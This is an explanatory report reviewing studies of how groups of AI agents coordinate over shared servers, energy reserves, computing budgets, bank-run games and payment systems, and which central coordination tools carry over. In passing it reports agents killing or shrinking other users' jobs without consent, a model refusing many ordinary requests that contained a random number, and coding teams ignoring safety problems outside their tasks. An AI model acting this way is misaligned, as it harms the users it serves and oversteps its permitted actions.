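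None of the five models tested reached that level. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing didn't solve the problem.

Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. The Luna and Haiku agents lost nothing by all choosing A when only six jobs remained or when they had a second round to finish.

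### How this differs from banks' caution

The agents left server A unused much as banks kept paying slowly in September 2001 after engineers had largely restored their communications, but the likely causes differ. A bank may know that every computer is working and still wait, because paying early is expensive if the others hold back. The agents had no such reason to avoid A, since any agent that tried it alone would have finished its job. They stayed away because they were relying on an old report and had no indication that A could have recovered.

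The remedies differ too. Better information was enough to get agents to try the server, but cautious banks may also need cheaper credit or a reason to trust each other. Once banks start paying, each payment makes it easier for others to pay, so a central bank can safely urge them all to resume at once. When a server recovers, however, each additional request makes it harder for the others to get through, so agents need to know both that the server is back and which of them should use it.

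### Random numbers as tiebreakers

Agents that receive identical prompts have no basis for dividing themselves between two servers. Ezaki and colleagues gave them a basis by adding a random number to each prompt, without saying what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
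| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns used the same prompts, grouped differently. Sol chose A about as often in both, so the gain came from agents within a group making different choices. In an earlier run, Sol never chose B, the small server, when its number was below 0.7 and usually did when the number was higher. Different numbers therefore spread the agents out, while a shared high number could send most of a group to B. Luna and Haiku largely ignored the numbers. In a separate test, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

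Explicit rules worked better for some models. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A, Sol and Haiku complied and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule, which let agents with higher numbers choose freely, raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the Luna agents with a free choice also chose B. Even if every agent follows the rule, it can't guarantee eight completed jobs, because the number of agents that draw a low number varies. The researchers suggest using a coordinator that sees all the jobs and assigns each to a server, but they didn't test one.

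Different numbers alone are not enough. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked AI agents in groups of four to choose whether to take part in an activity. The target was for one third to take part, and a group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)<sup>2</sup>, where *f* was the share that did. If each agent independently took part with probability 1/3, the average loss would be 0.056.

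When each agent had a private random number or identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses of 0.041 to 0.051. When all four agents saw the same random identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, and the loss rose to about 0.2. Both models mostly followed the rule of taking part if the identifier, divided by its largest possible value, was below the target.

A common type of identifier begins with the time of its creation, so four made in the same millisecond differ but start with the same digits, and they currently have low values. More than 90% of agents with these identifiers took part, and the loss approached 0.4. Even when agents were told to choose at random and independently, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were unanimous when their agents shared an identifier.

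### A reserve that renews more slowly as it runs down

Spreading agents out doesn't help when they all draw on one resource and together need more than it can supply. Overuse then also leaves less for later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a shared electricity reserve. Four agents running on the same model met their own nighttime demand by cutting consumption, using private batteries or drawing on the reserve. If that fell short, they bought backup power. They couldn't communicate and were instructed to maintain their own service. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce later capacity, but no instruction to preserve it.

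A reserve of *S* kilowatt-hours with a capacity of *K* renews by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

each round, where *r* sets the speed. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full. In the scarcest of the four main settings, *K* starts at 60 and *r* is 0.611, so a half-full reserve regains at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours. The agents together needed 11. If they draw the full amount, the reserve shrinks and renews more slowly. At 15 kilowatt-hours, it regains only about 6.9.

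The experiment had 180 runs of 24 rounds with GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. When demand was at or below peak renewal, all three models kept the reserve at or very near half full. When demand was 10% above peak renewal, all three began to deplete it. At 20% above, agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs with low reasoning effort, on average between the 14th and 20th round. Agents had to buy backup power, more than 90% of it in the second half of the run.

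The agents could have avoided running down the reserve. In the scarcest setting, they could have closed the gap at full capacity if each had saved about half a kilowatt-hour of its 10 kilowatt-hours of nighttime demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four agents would have sustained the reserve, and so would self-interested agents that valued service in each round at 95% of service in the round before. At 90%, self-interested agents would have depleted it much as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the models were impatient or failed to understand how the reserve renews.

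More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion with Gemini, but made no significant difference with GPT or Grok. Private random numbers would have been little use, because the four agents needed to withdraw slightly less and could all have withdrawn the same amount. The agents choosing servers, by contrast, needed to make different choices.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

A single agent acting for all users can weigh their requests against each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers had to get code changes tested and merged before a deadline, patients competed for appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed joint orders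 or bookings.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5. The team agents could exchange messages.

| Environment | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

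In joint orders and bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

Each agent initially saw only its own user's request, so the agents did not all receive the same information, yet they still coordinated badly. In the computing task, many never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Without messages, teams in the computing task achieved only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

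A single agent does better than a team partly because it has all the facts. When each clinic patient gave the relevant information in one call, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared for three of the five models. It was larger when the facts arrived over several calls. But for 57% of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed in these multi-call cases, the agent handling the patient had all the facts about the urgency by its last action and still didn't book the appointment.

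Teams could do as well as a single agent if they had the right rules. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams serving four or eight users then outperformed the single agent. For code changes, a shared order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change raised the result to 97%. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, above the 84% the single agent achieved without those instructions.

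The main problem with joint orders was timing. A user's request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5's teams honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. Allowing only a designated leader to place the order made almost no difference, because a leader could also pay before reading its messages.

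## How do AI agents behave in payment and bank-run games?

The agents in those experiments shared servers, roads and computing budgets. Few researchers have tested agents on the choice banks face between sending money now and holding on to it. The closest tests either put one agent in charge of a bank's payments or have many agents play depositors, lenders or investors who can withdraw their money.

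### One agent as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model since replaced by newer models, act as a bank's cash manager. They described three situations and asked what it would do in each, repeating each question ten times in fresh sessions.

| Situation | o3's usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|
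| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come up next period. | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 this period and a 50% chance of facing an urgent $10 payment in the next. | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must buy liquidity in advance at 1.5%. It has to pay $5 in the first period and probably $10 in the second, and will almost certainly receive $5 in each. | Buy $5 | 8 of 10 |

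In the first situation, o3 was very cautious. It held both payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. Delaying $2 for certain to avoid a 0.5% chance of delaying $10 makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar costs at least 2 / (0.005 × 10) = 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. The prompt gave no costs, so o3's caution wasn't necessarily a mistake.

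The second choice is harder to defend. Sending the $1 leaves the bank with $9, and sending the $2 leaves it with $8. Either way, it can make the urgent payment if and only if the expected $2 arrives, so sending the $2 would have settled more at no extra risk. Aldasoro and Desai also consider o3's choice not fully optimal.

In the third situation, buying $5 is the bank's cheapest choice if it can use money received in a period to make that period's payments. This costs 7.5 cents and almost always covers every payment. Buying $10 would cost 15 cents. Buying nothing would cost more than 20 cents on average, because the bank would usually have to delay the urgent payment and then borrow.

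An agent built on GPT-5 also completed an online questionnaire of such cases by itself. It tended to ask for human help with suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million.

But the agent always acted alone, and its actions didn't affect the 90% chance of receiving $2. In a real system, that chance depends on the other banks. If they used the same model, they might also hold back small payments in case something urgent came up. Such caution could spread, as it did in Afonso and Shin's simulation, but a test of one agent can't show whether it would.

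Castro, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating policy functions in payment systems using reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to study two banks that affect each other. According to Aldasoro and Desai, these banks needed extensive training before they learned to keep money in reserve, and the researchers had to build every cost into the score the banks maximized. o3 needed neither the training nor a score with the costs built in, but its task was also simpler.

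### Three games in which holding back hurts everyone

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) put groups of agents into three financial games. All the agents in a group ran on the same language model, and the study covered seven. In the basic version, agents couldn't communicate and saw only the totals from the previous round.

In the bank-run game, 15 depositors have a total of 15 units in a bank for 12 rounds. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. Once the bank has used up its small cash reserve, it pays withdrawals by selling assets for 0.85 that would be worth 1.131 at the end. It can pay out 8.48 units, more than half of all deposits, before its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes. If it fails just past that point, the remaining depositors get about 0.84 per unit. Let *q* be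 the chance that the bank survives. Ignoring the option to withdraw later, a depositor does better to stay if

1.114*q* + 0.84(1 − *q*) > 1,

which means that *q* must be above about 58%. That is close to the 60% confidence a bank needed in the two-bank fee game.

In the debt-rollover game, eight creditors have lent money to one borrower. Two loans come due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each creditor can demand repayment or renew for one round. The borrower has almost no cash, and its first assets mature in round 4. Until then, it can raise money only by selling assets at 70% of face value. If both creditors in round 1 demand repayment, the borrower has to sell so many assets that it can't cover its other debts, and it defaults at once.

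In the crowdfunding game, 15 backers can each pledge one unit, and a project can launch once it has 14. Backers earn 15% on their pledges if it launches and get their pledges back if it never does. Idle money earns 3% a round, while pledged money earns nothing until the project launches, so each backer would like the others to pledge first.

### Paying, asking or organizing

Fu and colleagues then tried three mechanisms that let agents commit to leaving their money in, which the program enforces by blocking withdrawals. The mechanisms are described below for the bank-run game. In the other two games, the borrower or the project's founder takes the bank's place.

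With paid commitments, the bank starts a round by offering chosen depositors a bonus for staying a set number of rounds. A depositor who accepts can't withdraw until those rounds are over. The bank pays the bonus only if it survives, but the bonus counts as a debt as soon as the depositor accepts, which brings the bank closer to insolvency. Everyone can see the total promised. The bank can also show certified terms and acceptances to depositors of its choice.

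With unpaid agreements, the bank asks chosen depositors to sign without offering them anything. Signers immediately lose the ability to withdraw, but they can give notice in one round and be free to withdraw in the next. They can see how much money the agreement covers, and the bank may show the certified total to others.

With coalitions, depositors organize themselves by joining a group that exists from the first round but starts out empty. A depositor who joins can't withdraw, and the other members see its balance. Members can vote to announce the group's total to outsiders. Leaving takes three rounds, and a member who leaves can't come back.

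The table shows how often each game ended in failure. Each figure comes from 35 games, five for each model.

| Game | No mechanism | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

In the bank-run and debt games, paying for commitments worked less well than asking for them. The bonuses used up the bank's or borrower's financial strength, so it offered few. In crowdfunding, payment produced the most launches but hardly sped them up. Successful projects launched in round 3.3 on average, compared with 3.4 without a mechanism and 1.3 with coalitions.

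Much of the benefit is mechanical, because locked-in deposits can't be withdrawn. The bank fails only after losing 8.48 of its 15 units, so it is safe as long as depositors have locked in at least 6.52. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. At that level, the remaining depositors can bring down the bank only if they withdraw nearly everything, so it hardly matters whether they trust one another.

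The agents also seemed to become more confident. Depositors outside the coalitions reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given round, but the figure rose toward 53% without a mechanism. However, the outsiders also faced a healthier bank, and the mechanisms gave agents more recent information.

Fu and colleagues emphasize early commitment. When more than 45% of agents had committed within three rounds, 82% of games succeeded, compared with 37% when no more than 10% had. However, models that commit readily may also be less inclined to run, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of early commitment.

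### How small doubts add up

The failure rates without a mechanism depend partly on how the agents made their choices. Each round, every depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the program used it to draw the action at random. A depositor who reports 5% each time has a 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 46% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds. If all of them report 7%, expected withdrawals exceed the 8.48 units the bank can pay out, so the bank can fail even if every depositor strongly prefers to stay. Agents didn't know how many rounds the game would last, so they couldn't easily allow for this cumulative risk.

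The prompt also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals might signal danger. Agents that had to answer only "stay" or "withdraw" might have run less often, and Fu and colleagues suggest testing this. But the reported chance of withdrawing rose too high for small doubts to be the whole explanation.

Improving the bank's finances helped little. Fu and colleagues repeated the bank-run game with four of the models after giving the bank more cash and more profitable assets. The bank still survived only 3 of 20 games without a mechanism.

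### Learning to run, or reasoning about it

In *Ex Machina* (2025), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared investors that learn by trial and error with investors that reason. They presented the results at the Bank for International Settlements in December 2025, and the ECB published the full paper in May 2026.

Fifty investors own shares in a fund, and 30 of them can redeem a share for 1 now or stay. To pay them, the fund must sell 25% more assets than it pays out, and those who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, staying pays

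2*θ*(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. If *θ* is below 0.5, redeeming is better even if nobody else does it. If all 29 other active investors redeem, staying pays about 1.31*θ*, so above about 0.76 staying is better whatever the others do. Between those values, an investor does best by copying the others, as in the stag hunt.

The learning investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each estimated the payoffs from redeeming and staying at each level of *θ*, and moved the estimate a tenth of the way toward each new payoff. All 30 ended up redeeming when *θ* was below about 0.56 and staying when it was above, which is the best cutoff for an investor who expects the others to decide by coin flip.

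Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. Investors who stayed got their share of a doubled investment with probability *θ*, and otherwise nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. But the learners now redeemed even when *θ* was about 0.8, where staying is better whatever the others do.

If everyone stays and *θ* is 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would cut a learner's estimate to 1.6 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.94, less than the 1 it gets by redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. After such a run, the learner redeems and seldom tries staying again, so it doesn't find out that its estimate is too low. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then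 avoids cold ones too.

In the June 2025 draft by Anand and colleagues, a single learner with no other active investors behaved similarly. The problem therefore comes mainly from how the program learns, and less from guarding against what others might do. A program that learned when to send a bank's payments might have the same problem. After a few expensive mornings when no money came in, it could start to wait every day and never learn that the other banks were paying early again.

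The reasoning investors ran on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and got no training in the game. They redeemed when *θ* was low and stayed when it was high. Default risk made almost no difference because they calculated average payoffs. In the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed. At a *θ* of 0.55, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, and some assumed even odds, even though they all had the same prompt and the researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum.

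The split largely reflected different guesses about what the others would do. When each investor saw *θ* with its own random error of up to 0.05, they all assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and total redemptions closely followed the theory. The private signals helped these agents reason alike, unlike the private random numbers in the server experiments, which helped some agents make different choices.

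Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest private signals as a possible remedy for the agents' poor coordination. The signals make behavior more predictable, but they do not prevent every needless run. In theory, investors with private signals stay only when *θ* is above about 0.57, even though they would be better off if they all stayed whenever it was above 0.5.

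### Depositors who read each other's posts

Real depositors also talk to each other. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated depositors who decide whether to withdraw and can write posts that others can read. A language model makes each depositor's decisions, and the depositors differ in their tolerance for risk and in how much they trust social information. Rajan and Ruaño based the depositors' network on Twitter activity in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

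More connections among a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. Runs also spread between banks, and the risk of failure jumped once the rate of information spillover between them reached about 0.10. In a scenario based on 2023, the simulated banks failed in the same order as the real ones, and uninsured depositors withdrew much more.

This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, whose agents did better when they could share information, but the information was of a different kind. Their coalitions shared certified totals of money that its owners could not withdraw right away. A post doesn't commit its author to anything, and it can spread alarm as easily as reassurance.

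### Are agents more cautious than people?

Only Rajan and Ruaño compared their agents with people. They found that an ordinary language model reproduced the main patterns from a laboratory bank-run experiment, and that attempts to tune it made it less realistic. This suggests that agents respond to some of the same things as people, but it doesn't show that they run equally often.

Theory is only a partial benchmark for the agents' behavior, because both a full run and no run can be equilibria in a bank-run game. The frequent runs that Fu and colleagues observed therefore don't contradict the theory, though they are the worse outcome. The Q-learners facing default risk showed the clearest excess caution.

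The choice of model made a large difference. Without a mechanism, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents saved the bank in all five games, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash agents failed to save it in any of their five. Yet the DeepSeek agents failed in all five debt-rollover games, while the Sonnet agents won three of five, so a model that succeeds in one game may not succeed in another. With such a small sample, even a model that lost all five games could have a true success rate as high as 43%.

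Wording also affects the models' choices. When Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and called the options "Action A" and "Action B", R1 was less likely to choose the equivalent of redeeming. They suspect that financial language triggers caution the model learned in training. Telling the same story in everyday language, without equations, made no significant difference. In the earlier draft, OpenAI's 4o-mini switched suddenly from redeeming to staying, but the switch became gradual when the model was reminded of the previous round's outcome.

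None of these studies put many language-model agents into a full payment system. In November 2025, Aldasoro and Desai proposed building a simulator that would do so, to study gridlock. The games described here have many agents but no payments between them, and o3 managed payments alone.

The bank-run results may therefore exaggerate how badly such agents would do in a payment system. Heavy withdrawals force a bank to sell assets at a loss, which depositors can't undo later. When a bank delays a payment, the money stays in the system and the bank can still send it an hour later. Crowdfunding is more like payments in this respect, because a backer who waits can still pledge in the next round, and agents failed least in that game. But a crowdfunding project needs to launch only once, while banks have to keep paying one another all day.

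## Which central coordination designs carry over to AI agents?

The commitments that steadied the bank-run games worked mainly because a program could block withdrawals. Central banks and payment operators have other tools. They offset queued payments, lend in emergencies, charge for delay, cap what banks can send and publish common rules. Each tool depends on some feature of money or banks that may have no equivalent among AI agents.

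### Offsetting debts, and waiting for work

An offsetting queue works only if debts are in one interchangeable unit. Suppose three agents trade computing credits, each good for a minute on any processor in a shared pool. A owes B 50 credits, B owes C 40 and C owes A 30, but none has any credits left. Subtracting 30 from every debt cancels 90 of the 120 credits owed without anyone paying. A then owes B 20 and B owes C 10, so if A received 20 credits, it could pay B, and B could then pay C.

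Now suppose the same agents are writing a program together. A can't design the screens until B delivers the database layout. B can't lay out the database until C lists the features, and C wants to see A's screens before listing them. This is also a ring, but the agents can't subtract a list of features from a database layout the way they could subtract one debt from another. They can't settle all three obligations at once either, because nobody has made anything to hand over. One agent has to start from a guess and revise it later, or somebody has to divide the work differently.

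A coordinator could still help if each agent had finished its piece but was withholding it until it got the piece it wanted. The coordinator could collect all three pieces and release them together. This joint exchange requires only that the pieces exist, while netting also requires that they be interchangeable. For example, *TradeMech* (2026), a method for netting trades in financial markets, applies only where people trade one or two kinds of interchangeable object.

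When agents owe each other money, offsetting should carry over with little change, since it already works among ordinary firms. *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (2026) cites a Romanian government service that nets companies' unpaid invoices across the country. Debts that form a chain instead of a ring need some outside money, but one transfer can clear several debts. In an example from *Cycles Protocol* (2025), Alice owes Bob, who owes Bill, who owes Ben, who owes Carol. If the debts are equal, a single transfer from Alice to Carol clears all four.

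A system that pools agents' money, as AgentBank does, may need little offsetting. A payment between two AgentBank accounts just changes two balances and uses no reserves. A payment to an outsider goes through at once if the reserve covers it and everything already queued. Otherwise it waits its turn, and if it expires first, the money goes back to the payer. Xiang and colleagues cite the research on liquidity-saving mechanisms, but their queue doesn't search for matching payments. It holds only payments leaving the system, which can't offset each other.

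### Can anyone supply more of what agents lack?

A central bank can end a shortage quickly because it creates the money that banks settle in. The operator of a computing pool can issue credits just as easily, but a credit is only a claim on a processor. If the processors are already busy, doubling the credits makes the queue longer. The operator may be able to rent more processors from a cloud company, but that is more like borrowing from another bank than creating money. It moves existing capacity around, so it fails when everyone is short of processors.

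Human reviewers are even harder to find at short notice. Cursor's agents made about 1,000 code changes an hour. If a person needed six minutes to check each one, keeping up would take 100 reviewers working without a break.

Adding agents doesn't always help either. If a share *p* of a job can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits the speedup from *n* workers to

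1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*].

Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* is 0.9, and only 1.2 times as fast when it is 0.2. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* by assigning 20 programming subtasks in advance to up to five agents. The typical speedup was about 2.2 times when most subtasks were independent, and almost zero when most depended on earlier ones. A fourth agent added to the ring of agents waiting for each other's work would also have to wait.

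Without a lender that can create the resource, the nearest substitute is a reserve set aside in advance. Its size depends on whether agents tend to run short together. Suppose each of *N* agents needs *m* dollars on average over some period, with standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between any two agents' needs is *ρ*. According to Xiang and colleagues, a shared reserve must hold roughly

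*m* + *zs*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

per agent, where *z* is larger the more rarely the reserve may run out. For a single agent the square root is 1. For 1,000 agents with unrelated needs it is 0.03, so the safety margin almost disappears. If the correlation is 0.2, it is 0.45, and adding more agents barely lowers it. The formula assumes that total demand follows a bell curve. In simulations with a more realistic pattern, it understated the required reserve by up to 29%.

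Those simulations also show where AgentBank's savings come from. Letting ten agents with the same owner share an account cut idle money by 23% to 46%. Pooling across all owners raised that reduction to between 32% and 76%, and settling payments on the pool's own books added another 2 to 21 percentage points. The simulations used artificial payments because most recorded activity on x402, the agents' payment protocol, is fictitious or internal to one operator.

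A reserve is also costly to hold, so its manager will be tempted to invest it. Xiang and colleagues replayed a freeze from April 2026, when the money available for withdrawal from a large cryptocurrency lending market fell from $534 million to less than $25,000 in a day. They assumed that AgentBank had invested there and that depositors withdrew 10% of their money. With 10% of deposits held in reserve, 0.4% of payments by value failed. Raising the reserve to 15% prevented all failures but lowered the bank's yearly return from 4.24% to 4.01%. When depositors withdrew 25%, it took a 30% reserve to prevent all failures.

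AI agents also leave a central coordinator much less time to respond. In 2001, Federal Reserve staff could spend three days telephoning banks. In a simulated run on AgentBank, automated depositors claimed the whole reserve within 27 seconds of learning about a loss, while human depositors took 2.6 hours. The 27 seconds depends on an assumed reaction time, typically one minute, but no plausible reaction time would allow for a meeting. The response therefore has to be a rule that already exists. After a 5% loss, for example, paying the first half of all claims in full leaves only 90% for the other half. AgentBank instead pays every claim at 95%, so depositors gain nothing by being first. This still depends on quick reporting, because when the loss appeared in the accounts a minute late, human depositors got only 93.4%.

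### Charging for delay, or for haste

A late fee can work on banks because waiting harms other banks and the fee reduces the waiting bank's profits. Neither is certain with AI agents. An agent will respond to a fee only if its instructions tell it to minimize costs, or if its owner sees the bill and changes the instructions. None of the experiments with shared files or servers charged agents for delay, so there is no direct evidence on how agents would respond.

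The fee may also need to be reversed. An agent that waits when a server is overloaded makes room for others, so the operator should charge for requests at busy times. For locked files, it makes more sense to charge agents for holding a lock than for waiting for one. The simplest deadline is a lock that expires. Expiring locks would have freed the files that Cursor's agents forgot to release, but a lock could also expire in the middle of an edit. The system would then have to reject the unfinished edit or check it against the next agent's changes.

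Prices can also create a new contest. If AgentBank paid early claims in full after a loss, automated depositors might bid against each other for earlier places in the queue. In Xiang and colleagues' model, the bidding would cost depositors more than the loss once their claims exceeded the bank's assets.

Some delays are outside an agent's control. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, recommends human approval for agents' high-risk or high-value payments. But it warns that waiting for approval can increase liquidity risk if other payments depend on the delayed one. A late fee would then penalize the agent for a delay its supervisor caused. Quotas averaged over a month, like those in CHAPS, would leave more room for such delays.

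### Caps and reservations

Caps carry over best. They work for banks because the payment system can measure what each bank sends and refuse anything above the limit. A program can likewise measure an agent's requests, memory use or spending and enforce a limit without the agent's cooperation, so caps depend less on the agent's judgment than fees or instructions do.

In AgentBank, an owner gives each agent a mandate that limits the size of a payment, the total per period and the permitted recipients. This also limits the damage if somebody steals the agent's key. If the allowance is ℓ per period of length *w*, a thief who has the key for a time *T* can spend at most

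ℓ × (⌈*T*/*w*⌉ + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up, and never more than the account holds. With an allowance of $20 a day, a theft that lasts 36 hours can cost at most $60, because 36 hours can touch three different days.

Caps can also prevent overloads, though they may not be enough alone. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which 11 coding agents shared one account with a model provider. Three crashed because of connection errors, although the provider could have served all 11 in turn. According to the paper, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes. Agyemang and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and the provider, caps simultaneous requests, tracks the provider's limits, gives each agent a budget and resends failed requests.

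Most of their tests used simulated agents and a simulated provider. In six scenarios with 10 to 50 agents and either tight limits or frequent errors, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without the program, compared with 0% to 18% with it. They then switched off parts of the program in a scenario modeled on the original incident.

| What was running | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
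| Only the cap on simultaneous requests | 9 |
| Everything except resending | 7 |
| Everything except the cap | 0 |
| Everything | 0 |

The cap alone worked no better than doing nothing. But resending was bound to matter most in this scenario, because 13% of requests failed at random, which no cap can prevent, and a simulated agent gave up for good after its first failure. Differences of one or two agents also mean little, since the full program lost two agents in the main comparison and none in this one.

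Agents could resend failed requests themselves, but Agyemang and colleagues argue that they would all do so at once. Their formula doubles the wait each time, then adds a random extra of up to one basic interval. With an interval of one second, the waits are 1 to 2 seconds, then 2 to 3, then 4 to 5. Ten agents that failed together would resend within the same second, so the program also makes them pass through the cap. A longer random wait would spread them out without a coordinator. The tests didn't include agents that resend on their own, so they don't show how much the central program adds.

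The same approach can keep a shared computer from running out of memory. *ToolSched* (2026) describes a central scheduler that staggers agents' commands.

Reservations are harder to carry over to AI agents. A bank knows roughly what it will owe, but a coding agent often can't state its needs in advance, which is also a problem for the banker's algorithm. Too small a budget does more damage to an agent than to a bank. A bank that reaches its limit waits and then sends the same payment, but an agent that runs out of budget halfway through a repair may leave the program broken. HiveMind therefore warns agents when they have used 85% of their budget and saves their work before stopping them.

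### When a coordinator publishes a rule

Banks follow common rules partly because the operator can see who breaks them. In Canada, most banks changed how they used Lynx on the same day, after the operator had explained the queue to them. AI agents can read a rule much faster than banks can, and a simple rule about which fork to grab first ended the deadlocks in DPBench. But that rule specified exactly what each agent should do, while a rule about a shared goal leaves open who should act.

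*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this second kind. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

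A single agent usually leaned toward catching more cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore poorly predicted how its teams would do on another.

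Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by having the manager either write a document of safety requirements for the whole system or appoint one coder as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code. The table shows the average gain over the unmodified team on the sepsis task. The last column estimates how much of the gain came from agents testing the finished program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it.

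| Change | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Document and lead | 32 | 62% |

The document made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it didn't get them to check whether the parts worked safely together, as the safety lead did. Without a safety lead, agents tended to stay within their assigned tasks even when they saw a problem elsewhere, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety.

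The combination was also the most reliable on the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility explained less on this task, and it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The estimates in the last column are less certain than the gains because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the documents and leads but not whether agents ran a test.

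These teams neglected a shared goal rather than jamming, but the same problem can arise in a jam, where every agent may be able to see that work has stopped while none thinks it is responsible for restarting it. A published rule should therefore specify which agent restarts the work and give that agent the authority to do so.

### Strangers without a rulebook

Payment systems can rely on caps and penalties because their members are few and known. CHAPS had 21 banks in 2014, all of which had agreed to its rules. But an owner of AI agents can start a hundred of them in minutes, and an agent that has used up its limit may return under another name. Giving every agent an equal share of a resource also gives the largest total share to the owner with the most agents.

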